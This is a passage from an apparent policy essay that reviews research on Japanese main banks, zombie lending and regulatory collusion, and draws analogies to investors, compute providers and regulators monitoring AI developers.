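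Concern for its reputation can also lead a main bank to rescue a hopeless firm. Other clients often cannot tell whether a firm is in temporary trouble or beyond saving, so closing a hopeless one may look to them like a broken promise. The government also wanted main banks to rescue troubled firms, to avoid social and economic instability, and it could punish an uncooperative bank by refusing it licences for new branches.

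However, a bank that has to pay for its own bad rescues has a strong reason to avoid them. Aoki and Dinc stress that this holds only if nobody else compensates the bank. Japanese banks' protected profits were a kind of compensation, and they paid for both useful and wasteful rescues. It is hard to say how many were wasteful. Large firms rarely failed, but good selection by the banks or fast economic growth might also explain their survival.

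### How the strongest clients left

Growth slowed in the mid-1970s, and companies needed to borrow less while the government needed to borrow more. The government's deficit peaked at 5.5 per cent of national output in 1979. Banks resisted buying so many government bonds at artificially low rates, and in 1977 the Ministry of Finance let holders trade them at market prices. Controls on other interest rates then became harder to maintain.

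Companies gained new choices faster than savers did. Until the mid-1970s the Bond Issuance Committee decided which firms could issue bonds and how much they could raise. In 1979 the authorities permitted bonds without collateral, but only Toyota and Matsushita Electric met the conditions. By the end of the 1980s more than 500 firms did. Many others raised money abroad, where they needed no collateral.

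According to Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein (1993), in *The Choice Between Public and Private Debt*, banks provided more than 90 per cent of the debt of Japan's public companies in 1975 and less than half in 1992. Hoshi and Kashyap's figures show which manufacturers left:

| Bank debt as a share of assets | Earlier | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed manufacturers | 36 per cent (1975) | 13 per cent |
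| Small manufacturers | 29 per cent (1980) | 34 per cent |

Firms with high net worth were more likely to use bonds, as were the more successful members of industrial groups. Among firms run by their owners, however, Hoshi and colleagues found that the less successful ones tended to turn to bonds, possibly because a struggling owner had the most to gain from escaping a bank's attention. A monitor of AI developers could likewise lose both developers strong enough to do without it and developers with something to hide, if they could easily raise money or buy computing power elsewhere.

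Aoki and Dinc argue that some competition can strengthen a bank's commitment to rescue its clients. To illustrate this kind of reasoning, suppose that a bank with a good reputation earns 10 on a relationship loan and could earn 6 on an ordinary one. If competition from bonds cuts these profits to 7 and 2, the bank is poorer, but its reward for keeping its reputation rises from 4 to 5. The commitment may collapse if firms can issue bonds freely or there are too many banks. With too few banks, each can profit from its clients without promising them anything, so the best number is somewhere in between.

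Japan's main banks lost many of their best borrowers while savers kept depositing money with them. They could not easily move into other business and were not allowed to repackage and sell their corporate loans until 1990, so they turned to property lending. According to Lincoln's figures, bank lending to manufacturers grew by 5 per cent a year in the late 1970s and not at all in the late 1980s, while growth in real estate lending rose from 7 to 20 per cent a year. The banks judged these unfamiliar clients in the old way, relying on strong personal relationships and weak financial analysis. *The causes of Japan's financial crisis* (1998) adds that the government had loosened the rules without creating a proper system for supervising banks' risks.

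## Whether main banks disciplined firms or profited from them

The main banks turned to property lending after their best clients had left. In the 1990s, researchers used the accounts, loans and board appointments of listed companies to test whether the banks had monitored those clients well beforehand. Most found that banks stepped in when firms were in trouble. They disagreed about whose interests the banks served, and two scholars denied that main banks had monitored firms on behalf of others.

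### Clients in financial trouble

A firm that owes money to many lenders can fail even if its business is sound. A lender that forgives some of the debt bears the whole cost, while all the lenders share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A main bank with a large stake has less reason to wait. In *The role of banks in reducing the costs of financial distress*, Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein (1990) tested this idea on 125 listed manufacturers that got into trouble between 1978 and 1985. They counted a firm as in trouble if its operating income covered its interest payments in one year but not in the next two.

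Of these firms, 45 belonged to one of six keiretsu, large industrial groups whose companies gathered around a bank, traded with one another and held one another's shares. Over the next three years, a typical group firm invested the equivalent of 41 per cent of its plant and equipment, while an otherwise identical firm outside the groups invested 28 per cent. Since plant wears out at roughly 10 per cent a year, the group firm's capacity grew and the other firm's shrank slightly. Outside the groups, firms that relied more on one lender also invested more. An increase in the largest lender's share of bank loans from 23.5 to 38.1 per cent was associated with 28 per cent more investment.

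Group and non-group firms invested at similar rates until the second year of trouble, so group firms had not simply been investing more all along. The year after, group firms' investment rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. In a companion study from 1991, Hoshi and colleagues found that group firms' investment also depended less on how much cash they had.

Higher investment does not prove that the banks chose well, because a bank that kept lending to a hopeless firm would raise its investment too. Hoshi and colleagues concede that they have no clear-cut way to tell the difference, but point out that banks reorganised their clients as well as funding them. When the 1973 oil shock cut demand for Mazda's rotary-engine cars, which used a lot of fuel, Sumitomo Bank and its affiliated trust bank sent executives to run parts of the company, lent to it cheaply and pressed suppliers for better prices.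 Mazda recovered. But one famous success is weak evidence of how often banks backed the right firm, and the sample leaves out 25 firms that merged, split or sold major assets, some of which may have been failed rescues.

### When top executives lost their jobs

A more direct sign of discipline is whether bad managers get replaced. Kang and Shivdasani (1995), in *Firm Performance, Corporate Governance, and Top Executive Turnover in Japan*, studied top executive departures outside normal succession. These were more likely when a firm earned less than others in its industry, when its shares did badly or when it made an operating loss. The link with earnings was stronger at firms with a main bank, which were also more likely to choose a successor from outside. Performance improved afterwards, though firms at a low point often improve anyway.

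*'Outside' Intervention in Japanese Companies* (Kaplan and Minton, 1993) examines appointments of former bankers, and of people from other companies, to the boards of large firms. Both kinds of appointment were more likely after poor share performance, but bankers also tended to be appointed when the firm was losing money. Many more top executives than usual left in the year of an appointment. Some of these board seats may have been comfortable jobs for retiring bankers, but that alone would not explain the departures.

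Main banks may not have been essential to disciplining executives. Miyajima, Ogawa and Saito (2017), in *Changes in Corporate Governance and Top Executive Turnover*, studied the years from 1990 to 2013, when main banks lost influence and institutional investors bought many more shares. Executives' jobs remained as sensitive to their firms' performance as before, but the measures that mattered most shifted from return on assets to return on equity and share prices, which are closer to what shareholders care about.

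### What brought the bankers in

Morck and Nakamura examined 383 large manufacturers from 1981 to 1987 and found 171 cases in which bankers joined a board. They estimated how the chance of an appointment depended on the firm's results relative to its industry in the previous year.

| Firm's results in the previous year | Chance of an appointment, group firms | Chance of an appointment, other firms |
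|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.4 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Share return in the worst tenth | 8.8 per cent | No significant effect |
| Cash flow and interest cover in the worst quarter | 15 per cent | 7.4 per cent |
| Cash flow and interest cover in the worst tenth | 18 per cent | 7.6 per cent |

They open their article by saying that poor share prices did not predict appointments at group firms, but their results show that this was true only of firms outside the groups. For both kinds of firm, a shortage of cash mattered more than a poor share price.

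Bankers also responded more to a slump across an industry than to a firm that fell behind its rivals. Across the whole sample, an average firm had a 6.3 per cent chance of an appointment. This rose to 6.8 per cent if its share return was in the worst tenth relative to its industry, and to 8.4 per cent if it kept pace with an industry in the worst tenth. A monitor judging managers would respond more to a firm that fell behind its rivals, since managers can't help an industry-wide slump, whereas a creditor mostly needs to know whether it will be repaid. Kang and Shivdasani found no link between an industry's performance and unusual executive departures, so the banks may have made the appointments to protect their loans and judged the managers separately.

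The bankers tended to arrive late, after the firms' assets and sales had on average grown more slowly than their industry's for at least three years.

At firms outside the groups, employment grew 3 to 4 percentage points a year more slowly than in the rest of the industry, from the year a banker was appointed until two years later. Their shares did 10 per cent worse than the industry's in the year after the appointment. Group firms had no such slowdown in employment growth, and their shares did 9 per cent better in the year the banker arrived, perhaps because investors expected better management or a bailout. Morck and Nakamura conclude that banks protected their own loans at firms outside the groups and may have propped up weak firms inside them. *Bank Monitoring, Firm Performance, and Top Management Turnover in Japan* (2003) links changes of management to a firm's ability to meet its short-term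 obligations, which supports the view that banks acted as creditors.

### The price of a close relationship

Weinstein and Yafeh (1998), in *On the costs of a bank-centered financial system*, found that firms with close ties to a bank could get more credit when they had few other ways to raise money. But these firms paid more for their capital than other firms, and were no more profitable and grew no faster. Weinstein and Yafeh conclude that the banks kept most of the benefits of the relationship.

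Rajan's *Insiders and Outsiders* (1992) explains how good monitoring can let a bank profit at its client's expense. A bank that knows its client well can step in before a project goes wrong, but once the project has begun, that knowledge also gives the bank bargaining power over the profits. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a client's dependence on one supplier of money or services to extract better terms.

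Suppose a hypothetical firm needs to renew a loan of ¥100 million. Its bank knows that the firm's project is sound and would lend at 5 per cent. A rival bank cannot tell whether it is, and may wonder why the firm is looking for a new lender, so it asks for 12 per cent. The firm's own bank can therefore charge almost 12 per cent, and earns nearly ¥7 million a year from knowing more than its rivals.

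Hold-up can also discourage effort by the client's managers. Suppose they could raise the project's profit by ¥10 million through extra work that costs them the equivalent of ¥6 million. If they expect the bank to take half the gain when the loan next comes up for renewal, they would get only ¥5 million, so they don't do the work. The bank and the firm together miss out on a net gain of ¥4 million. According to Rajan, firms try to limit the bank's power by choosing which lenders to borrow from and which debts they must repay first.

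The higher price has other possible explanations. The economist Masahiko Aoki called it a fee that shareholders pay for monitoring, while Morck and Nakamura suggest it was an insurance premium for the chance of a rescue. But hold-up seems to better explain another of Weinstein and Yafeh's findings, that the banks lost market power when the government deregulated financial markets. Being able to issue bonds doesn't make a client less expensive for a bank to monitor or insure. Still, the higher price could have included a monitoring fee, an insurance premium and profit from hold-up.

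The clients' slow growth also leads Weinstein and Yafeh to suspect that banks discouraged risky but profitable investments. A lender would have reason to do this, because it gets the same interest however well a gamble turns out. The public might welcome a monitor of AI developers with this bias, but a monitor that held shares would be less likely to have it, because shareholders gain when a gamble succeeds.

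Firms that depended on banks also suffered when the banks got into trouble. Kang and Stulz (1997), in *Is Bank-Centered Corporate Governance Worth It?*, found that firms with a higher share of bank loans in their debt in 1989 had worse stock returns from 1990 to 1993 and also invested less. Hoshi and colleagues found the reverse for troubled firms around 1980, when the banks were healthy.

### The claim that main banks were a myth

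Miwa and Ramseyer (2001), in *The Myth of the Main Bank*, reject the standard account entirely. They accept that a firm's largest lender will watch it more closely than a small lender will, but deny that this bank monitored the firm on behalf of the other lenders or promised to rescue it.

They first argue that nobody has found such an agreement, written or spoken, although large banks and listed companies documented almost everything else. They also doubt that promising to rescue borrowers would have made business sense. Such a promise would have attracted the riskiest borrowers and encouraged the rest to take bigger risks, so a sensible bank would rather be known for punishing default.

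They support this with data on 120 listed firms that had made losses for at least three years in a row up to 1984. If main banks stood by troubled clients, such firms should have kept the same largest lender more often than healthy firms did. Among the larger firms, those in the Tokyo exchange's first section, they did not:

| Lender relationship, 1973–84 | All first-section firms | Loss-making first-section firms |
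|---|---|---|
| Kept the same main bank | 66.8 per cent | 60.3 per cent |
| Kept the same main bank, and it was one of the big commercial banks | 41.2 per cent | 25.9 per cent |

Miwa and Ramseyer add that main banks reduced their share of a troubled firm's loans about as often as they raised it. They think the banks that reduced their share were trying to get out before their competitors noticed the problem.

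These figures show no sign that main banks were unusually loyal to loss-making firms, but they do not establish that the banks abandoned them. The loss-making column covers only 52 firms, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about one time in three. The gap in the second row is larger, but that row does not distinguish firms that had never used a big commercial bank from those whose big bank left them. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that 34 per cent of the loss-makers kept some other kind of main bank, compared with 26 per cent of all firms, so part of the gap may reflect where these firms banked in the first place. A bank's share of a firm's loans can also fall because the bank has helped, for example by writing off some of what the firm owes.

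Miwa and Ramseyer's criticism of the lists of industrial groups is more damaging. The compilers of the most widely used list assigned firms to groups by where they borrowed. They added together loans from banks and insurers that had belonged to the same family before the war, and ignored loans from large banks with government ties. They put Tobu Railway in the Fuji group, for example, although Fuji Bank was only its fifth-largest lender. In five of the six groups, between 40 and 62 per cent of member firms in 1975 had the group's bank as their main bank. Researchers who used group membership as a sign of a main bank relationship therefore misclassified many firms.

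In earlier work defending the standard account, Hoshi and colleagues argued that repeated dealings in lending consortia kept main banks to their promises even without a written contract. Miwa and Ramseyer accept that the threat of exclusion from these consortia should work in theory. They doubt that the government's control of branch licences added much pressure, because the big banks opened only about one branch a year in the 1960s and a new branch took almost four years to recover its early losses.

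The two sides also disagree about what a rescue proves. Any bank, in Japan or elsewhere, may rescue a large debtor to protect its own loan. To show that a main bank was keeping a promise, one would need cases where it paid more than its own interests justified. Sheard's claim that main banks took more than their share of losses addresses this test, but Miwa and Ramseyer object that the evidence consists only of some rescues by some banks.

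In the 1960s, large firms took only 15 to 20 per cent of their loans from their lead bank. Miwa and Ramseyer argue that these firms would have used fewer banks if duplicated monitoring had been expensive. But even if it was expensive, a firm that feared hold-up by its lead bank would have had good reason to keep several lenders.

### What survives

The main findings would fare quite differently if Miwa and Ramseyer were right.

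| Finding | Source | If Miwa and Ramseyer are right |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled firms outside the groups invest more if they have one dominant lender | Hoshi and colleagues | Survives, because it uses actual loans |
| Troubled firms in groups invest more | Hoshi and colleagues | Says much less about main banks |
| Bankers join boards when firms lose money or run short of cash | Kaplan and Minton; Morck and Nakamura | Survives |
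| Banks treat group firms more gently | Morck and Nakamura | Says much less about main banks |
| Top executives leave after poor results | Kang and Shivdasani | Survives, but the main bank's part in it is less certain |
| Clients with close ties pay more for capital | Weinstein and Yafeh | In doubt, since Miwa and Ramseyer deny that group firms paid higher interest |
| One bank monitors for the others | Sheard | Fails |

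Random errors in the group lists would make the two kinds of firm look more alike, so the true differences would be larger than the studies found. But the errors may not be random, because the compilers sorted firms by their debts. The best-supported conclusion is that a bank with a lot of money at stake in a firm protected that money. There is much weaker evidence that it also acted on behalf of the other lenders, and a delegated monitor of AI developers would have to act on behalf of others in the same way.

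### Information and leverage over AI developers

The second premise of the case for a close monitor is that the relationship gives it information others lack. The Japanese studies support this only indirectly. Morck and Nakamura could predict banker appointments from the previous year's company accounts, so the appointments do not show that banks spotted trouble before anyone else. If banks overcharged clients through the kind of hold-up Rajan describes, they must have known more than their rivals. But Japan's restrictions on bonds could also have let banks overcharge clients they understood no better than anyone else did.

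The evidence is better for the third premise, that the monitor has effective power over the firm. Bankers joined boards, and top executives lost their jobs. But the banks seem to have acted mainly when they had doubts about being repaid, often after years of decline. By analogy, an investor or compute provider would probably wait until its own money was in danger before acting against an AI developer.

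Hold-up would create a further problem for AI oversight. A monitor that can halt a developer's work can also threaten to do so to get a better price, and outsiders might struggle to tell a safety measure from a bargaining tactic. The developer would then have a reason to hide warning signs, since the monitor could use them against it in the next negotiation.

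## Why exposed monitors keep supporting failing clients

A lender that wants to protect its money may be lenient with its borrowers. In the 1990s many Japanese banks protected their money, at least on paper, by lending more to firms that could not repay their existing debts.

The trouble began when share and land prices collapsed. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) reports that shares lost about 60 per cent of their value within three years of their 1989 peak, and that commercial land lost about half of its value in the ten years after 1992. Much of the collateral behind the banks' loans was now worth far less, just after the banks had moved heavily into property lending.

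When a borrower stops paying, its bank can seize collateral, push the firm into bankruptcy, or do nothing. Forbearance is a monitor's or regulator's choice not to enforce a right or rule that a troubled firm has triggered. A bank that evergreens goes further and lends a weak borrower more money, so that the firm can pay its interest and the bank need not report the old loans as bad.

### The arithmetic of a bad loan

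A bank has to fund part of its lending with its own capital. Banks with international business needed capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. Purely domestic banks needed at least 4 per cent.

A hypothetical international bank has capital of 425 and risk-weighted assets of 5,000. It needs capital of 400, so it has 25 to spare. A borrower who owes it 100 runs out of money. If the bank classes the loan as "at risk", it usually has to set aside 70 per cent of the loan as a reserve, which reduces its capital. If it restructures the loan, for example by cutting the interest rate, the loan moves to a "special attention" category that requires a reserve of at most 15 per cent.

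The bank can also lend the firm another 3 to cover a year's interest at 3 per cent. Peek and Rosengren explain in *Unnatural Selection* (2003) that a bank had to report a loan as nonperforming if the firm had missed interest payments for more than three months or declared bankruptcy, or if the bank had restructured the loan. A firm that pays its interest with borrowed money meets none of these conditions.

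| What the bank does | Reserve | Capital left | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes the loan as "at risk" | 70 | 355 | 7.1 per cent |
| Restructures it | 15 | 410 | 8.2 per cent |
| Lends 3 more to cover the interest | 0 | 425 | 8.5 per cent |

A bank that takes the first option breaks the rule. To comply again, it would have to raise 45 in new capital or shrink its risk-weighted assets below 4,440, which would probably mean refusing credit to healthy firms.

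Delaying the admission of a bad loan does not change what the borrower can repay. If a bank will only ever recover 30 of a loan of 100, it loses 70 by admitting the problem now and 73 by waiting a year at 3 per cent interest. For the extra 3, the bank appears healthy for another year. Japan's low interest rates made this delay cheap, since at 8 per cent it would have cost 8. Caballero and colleagues describe banks as gambling that the firms would somehow recover or that the government would bail them out.

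This lending is worse than the soft budget constraint that Aoki and Dinc describe, in which the new loan returns more than it costs. Here the bank expects to lose the new money too, and lends it only because of how the accounts will look.

Some banks increased their exposure further to delay a borrower's bankruptcy. Peek and Rosengren mention Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank, which took on loans to the retailer Mycal that other banks had called in. They also cite a newspaper's finding that banks had classed nearly 75 per cent of their loans to firms that went bankrupt in 2000 as sound or merely in need of monitoring. Regulators had their own reasons for tolerating these practices.

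### Which borrowers got more credit

If banks were evergreening, weak firms should have been more likely than strong ones to get new loans, especially from banks close to their capital minimum. Peek and Rosengren tested this with records of what each listed firm owed each of its lenders between 1993 and 1999. They noted whether each of these debts had grown over the year. They did not study reductions, because a loan can shrink when the firm repays it or when the bank forgives it or refuses to renew it.

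Weaker firms were more likely to get additional credit. The table compares two otherwise identical firms, one with a return on assets 3 percentage points lower (about one standard deviation). It converts Peek and Rosengren's coefficients into odds, meaning the chance that a loan grows divided by the chance that it does not.

| Lender | How much higher the odds are for the less profitable firm |
|---|---|
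| Main bank outside the firm's group | 34 per cent |
| Main bank in the firm's group | 31 per cent |
| Other bank in the group | 25 per cent |
| Non-bank lender in the group | 21 per cent |
| Other bank outside the group | 20 per cent |
| Government-controlled bank | 14 per cent |
| Non-bank lender outside the group | 5 per cent (not statistically significant) |

Peek and Rosengren found that main banks had the strongest tendency to lend more to weak firms. The only lenders without a clear tendency were non-banks, such as insurance companies, that had no group tie to the borrower. In the 2003 draft, unaffiliated banks also favoured weak firms, though less than main banks did, but Caballero and colleagues later summarised the study as finding no such pattern among them. Peek and Rosengren suspect that main banks or the government pressed unaffiliated banks to join rescues.

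The effect of a bank's own capital on its lending depended on the borrower. The draft's coefficients imply that for an average firm, the odds of getting more credit were about 8 per cent higher if the bank was within one percentage point of its minimum capital ratio than if it was more than two points above it. The odds were about 27 per cent higher for a firm one standard deviation below average in both profitability and liquid assets, and about 9 per cent lower for a firm equally far above average in both. Peek and Rosengren could not estimate every coefficient precisely, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that banks short of capital shifted credit from strong firms to weak ones.

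The banks seem to have responded more to their reported capital than to their real condition. Their lending did not clearly change when their share prices fell, though those prices should reflect what investors thought of their health. Reported capital also made the banks look stronger than they were. Peek and Rosengren quote the governor of the Bank of Japan, who told parliament that the banks' average capital ratio in March 2001 would have been 7 per cent by American standards, not the reported 11 per cent.

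Evidence from 1996–98, the worst years of the crisis, counts against a more charitable explanation, that main banks knew their clients well and picked out weak firms that were about to recover. If they had, those firms' shares should have done well after the banks lent to them. Instead, the shares did about 3 per cent worse in the year after a main bank increased its lending, allowing for the firm's industry and the market's general movement. Shares did not underperform in this way after loans from other banks outside the firm's group. For 1994–98 as a whole, the underperformance after an increase in total lending was too small to distinguish from chance.

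The published version of *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2005) reaches the same main conclusions, but its abstract no longer mentions the firms' poor performance afterwards, so the share-price result is best treated as a finding of the draft.

### Banks with enough capital

Peek and Rosengren's published article uses a probit model, in which each feature of a firm or bank raises or lowers a score that is then converted into a probability. The conversion curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same change in the score can mean a large or a small change in probability. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) “Unnatural Selection”*, object that the article judged the combined effect of a weak firm and a weak bank from the score alone. They reproduced its results with 95,566 observations on 1,215 firms and recalculated the effects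 as probabilities.

The main result still held. Banks within two percentage points of their minimum, which account for 71 per cent of the observations, favoured weak firms more than other banks did. But the other banks also moved credit from viable to unviable firms, which the wish to stay above the minimum does not obviously explain.

One possible answer is that a comfortable ratio could hide many bad loans. If the hypothetical bank had capital of 600, it would report a ratio of 12 per cent. It could class one or two loans like the one above as "at risk" and still comply, but a third would cut the ratio to 7.8 per cent. A bank that knew it had dozens of such loans might not want to start admitting to them.

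Inoue and colleagues point to other explanations. Banks may have accepted losses on a client in bad years in return for profits later, or kept lending cheaply to loss-making firms that were important in networks of suppliers and customers. Either could be a sensible commercial decision, so some of the lending that looks like evergreening may have had nothing to do with hiding losses.

### Firms that paid too little interest

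Caballero and colleagues studied the borrowers, looking for firms that paid suspiciously little interest. Banks and borrowers don't advertise subsidised loans, so the researchers first searched newspapers for reports of financial assistance to troubled companies. They found 120 cases from 1990 to 2004 in which the help was clearly described. Banks had forgiven debt in 44 of them and cut interest in 36, while only 19 involved new loans.

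They then calculated the least that each firm could plausibly have paid:

R* = (short-term loans × short-term prime rate) + (long-term loans × five-year average of the long-term prime rate) + (bonds × lowest recent rate on convertible bonds)

The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. Convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares, pay less interest than ordinary ones, so R* is a very low estimate. If a firm paid less than R*, Caballero and colleagues assumed its bank was subsidising it and called the firm a zombie.

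Suppose a firm has ¥4 billion of short-term loans, ¥4 billion of long-term loans and ¥2 billion of bonds, and the minimum interest rates on them are 1.5, 2.5 and 0 per cent respectively. It should pay at least ¥60 million + ¥100 million + 0 = ¥160 million in interest. If it pays only ¥120 million, it counts as a zombie.

By this test, between 5 and 15 per cent of listed firms were zombies in the years up to 1993, and about 30 per cent were by the early 2000s. They tended to be smaller than average and held about 15 per cent of all the firms' assets. The problem was worst outside manufacturing:

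| Share of industry assets held by zombies | 1981–93 average | 1996–2002 average |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 3 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Construction | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |

Foreign competition may explain the difference, because keeping an uncompetitive exporter alive would have taken enormous subsidies. Construction firms had few foreign rivals and suffered directly from the collapse in land prices.

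The test misses the purest form of evergreening, in which a bank lends a firm new money at a normal rate and the firm uses it to pay its old debts, because the firm's interest bill looks ordinary. The test can also flag healthy firms that borrowed at unusually low rates. Counting only firms that failed the test three years in a row reduces the flagged firms' share of assets in 2002 from 15 per cent to 9 per cent.

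### Who paid for the forbearance

Zombies also hurt firms that had nothing to do with the banks' decisions. A subsidised builder might bid ¥90 million for a job that will cost it ¥100 million, because its bank will cover the loss. A better builder that could do the work for ¥95 million would lose the contract and have less profit to invest. It would also have to compete for workers whom the first builder should have let go.

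Caballero and colleagues found that healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people as zombies' share of their industry grew. They estimate that if zombies had stayed as rare as they were before 1993, the typical healthy firm in wholesale trade would have invested more between 1993 and 2002. The extra investment would have equalled 43 per cent of the firm's capital, or more than three and a half years' worth of investment. A more cautious estimate is 17 per cent of capital.

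A struggling industry could both produce zombies and discourage healthy firms from investing, so Caballero and colleagues compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year to remove anything that affected both equally. The effect on investment remained, but the effect on hiring became much less certain once they also controlled for each firm's sales growth.

### Short of money or beyond saving

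Fukuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Why Did “Zombie” Firms Recover in Japan?*, report that few supposed zombies went bankrupt and that most recovered substantially in the first half of the 2000s. They also question the 30 per cent figure. As Goto and Wilbur (2017) explain in *Efficiency among Japanese SMEs*, very easy monetary policy in the 2000s let healthy firms borrow below the prime rate too. Fukuda and Nakamura's stricter test also includes a firm's profits and whether its borrowing grew. By that measure, zombies peaked at less than 15 per cent of listed firms in 2001, then stayed below 5 per cent until the global financial crisis.

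The recoveries make it hard to argue that every firm on cheap credit was hopeless, but they do not prove that the banks were right to wait. A stronger economy may have rescued firms that had already spent years holding back their competitors.

Peek later raised a more basic problem with his earlier evidence. A firm with low profits usually needs to borrow more, so its loans may grow because it asked for money, not because its bank was hiding a loss. An efficient manufacturer whose biggest customer pays late is a good firm to lend to, yet its accounts can look much like those of a manufacturer that loses money on everything it makes.

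Chakraborty and Peek (2017), in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms in Japan During the Lost Decade*, tried to separate the two. They measured the efficiency of 1,008 listed manufacturers by how much value each added with its labour and capital, and compared the boom of 1984–89 with 1993–2000. Less profitable firms tended to get larger loan increases, to almost the same extent in both periods. Since few people accuse the banks of evergreening in the boom, a borrower's low profits alone are poor evidence of it in the 1990s.

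Lending patterns are clearer when borrowers are compared by efficiency. Chakraborty and Peek sorted main banks into three groups by health, which they measured by comparing stock-market value with book value. In the 1990s, the healthiest main banks were more likely to increase loans to efficient firms and less likely to do so for inefficient ones. The least healthy main banks lent more to inefficient firms, whose productivity then tended to fall. Secondary banks, which had weaker ties to the borrower, mostly avoided inefficient firms, particularly if the firm's main bank was unhealthy. Borrowers' productivity generally rose after loans from secondary banks.

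Productivity might have fallen at some of these firms without the loans, because they were already in decline. The study also covers only manufacturing, where Caballero and colleagues found the fewest zombies. Still, it is probably the best evidence on what the banks were doing, because it does not count every request for money as a cover-up. Chakraborty and Peek conclude that misdirected lending was less widespread than people had thought, but substantial at unhealthy banks.

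It also suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Chakraborty and Peek think that banks could tell viable firms from hopeless ones and that evergreening was deliberate. An AI monitor could likewise have excellent information about a developer and still make bad decisions if it had enough to lose by acting on that information.

### When a monitor halts its client

The banks' choice can be written as a simple inequality. This stopping condition does not come from the banking literature. It is an inference from the evidence above, and it assumes that the monitor cares only about money and that halting the client removes the danger. Such a monitor halts a client only if

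p × s × H > c + w

Here p is the probability that the client will do harm if it continues, H is the size of that harm, and s is the share the monitor would bear. If the monitor halts the client, it loses income c and must book a write-down w.

A write-down often records a loss that has already happened, so the public has no reason to let the client continue just to avoid one. A monitor does have a reason if keeping the client going could let it delay the write-down or pass the loss to someone else.

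Suppose two banks have identical failing clients. If a client continues, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will do 100 of further damage, half of which would fall on its bank, so the expected cost to the bank is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Closing the client would lose the bank 5 in income. The first bank has already written down its loan, so it has no loss left to book (w = 0) and closes its client. The second would have to book a loss of 70, so it keeps supporting its client. It would do the same even if it expected to book the loss eventually and treated only a fifth of the 70 as a real cost, since 5 + 14 is more than 15.

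In Japan, several of these terms were distorted in the same direction:

| Term | What happened in Japan | Effect on the bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| p, the probability of harm | Banks hoped that weak firms would recover | Harm seemed less likely |
| s, the monitor's share | Banks hoped for a bailout, the state guaranteed deposits, and competitors lost business | Others would bear much of the harm |
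| H, the size of the harm | Lost investment and jobs at healthy firms did not appear in any bank's accounts | Much of the harm was easy to overlook |
| c, the income lost | The interest that weak firms paid was partly money the bank had just lent them | The client seemed more valuable than it was |
| w, the write-down | An honest classification could take the bank below its capital minimum | Halting the client became very expensive |

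The studies do not measure these terms separately, but they suggest which ones mattered. The write-down probably had a large effect, because evergreening was worse at unhealthy banks and at banks near their minimum capital. But it cannot explain all the evergreening if, as Inoue and colleagues found, banks with more capital also favoured weak firms. Those banks may have been counting on a bailout, or avoiding the public criticism that Caballero and colleagues say they would have faced for refusing credit in a recession.

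The main bank's duty to rescue its clients may have made things worse. Suppose a main bank had lent ¥2 billion of a firm's ¥10 billion debt but had to bear half of any loss under the loss-sharing convention that Sheard describes. If the loans were worthless, closing the firm would cost the bank ¥5 billion. That prospect gives the bank a reason to monitor carefully while the firm is healthy, but also a reason to keep the firm alive once it is beyond saving. If Miwa and Ramseyer are right that the convention was a myth, this part of the explanation fails, though main banks still had a reason to support failing clients because they usually had the largest loans to protect.

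An AI monitor could face the same problem if it had to pay a penalty whenever it halted a developer or admitted that its oversight had failed, because the penalty would add to the cost of stopping. A payment triggered by the harm itself would increase s instead, provided that the monitor could not hide the harm.

### Why a bigger stake may not help

People who favour a monitor with its own money at risk usually assume that more money makes it more careful. The stopping condition gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a disaster would wipe out the monitor's whole stake, E, but that it cannot lose more than that. Suppose also that halting the client would destroy a fraction h of the stake's value, which already includes any income the monitor expects to lose. The monitor then halts the client only if

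p × E > h × E

The size of the stake cancels out, so an investor would halt an AI developer's training run only if the chance of disaster (p) exceeded the fraction of the stake's value lost by halting (h). If halting would take 2 per cent off that value, the investor would stop the run only if the chance of disaster were above 2 per cent, whether the stake was $100 million or $10 billion. At a 1 per cent risk the run would continue, however much harm outsiders stood to suffer.

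A larger stake gives the monitor more reason to investigate, because investigating costs roughly the same however much it has invested. The monitor could therefore learn more about the danger without becoming any more willing to halt the client. For that to change, it would have to be liable for more than its stake, or lose a smaller fraction of its investment by halting the client.

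## How monitor, client and regulator came to protect one another

Japan's Ministry of Finance could have forced the banks to admit their losses. It supervised almost the whole financial industry, and *The "Jusen Problem"* (Milhaupt and West, 2004) describes how the big firms assigned employees to keep in daily contact with its officials. Yet for most of the 1990s the ministry let banks go on supporting insolvent clients. Perhaps the banks had won the ministry over with favours, or perhaps admitting the losses would have hurt it too. The difference matters for AI because banning favours would not stop a regulator from keeping quiet for its own reasons.

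### The price of silence

Collusion is an explicit or tacit understanding between a monitor and the firm it watches to conceal facts from the people the monitor serves. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of it in 1986. In his model, a principal pays a supervisor to look for information about an agent. The agent gains if the evidence stays hidden, so it may offer the supervisor something for keeping quiet.

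Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to an agency that regulates a monopoly for the United States Congress. The monopoly knows its own costs, and if they are low it can earn extra profit by claiming they are high. The agency only sometimes discovers the true costs. It cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found none, and Congress cannot tell whether that claim is true.

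Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth G to the agent, and that the agent has to spend 1 + λ to give the supervisor something worth 1. The extra λ reflects the risk of prosecution, for example, or the fact that an official would rather have cash than an expensive dinner. The agent can then offer the supervisor at most G / (1 + λ). If R is what the supervisor earns for reporting evidence, over and above what it earns for reporting nothing, it will tell the truth only if

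R ≥ G / (1 + λ)

Suppose a firm gains ¥100 million if its supervisor hides a bad finding, and must spend ¥2.50 for every ¥1 of benefit to the supervisor. The firm can then offer a benefit worth up to ¥40 million, so the principal has to pay the supervisor at least that much for reporting the finding. If one firm in ten has something to hide and the supervisor discovers it half the time, the principal pays in one case out of twenty, an average of ¥2 million per firm. A high salary can't replace this payment, because the supervisor receives it whether or not it reports.

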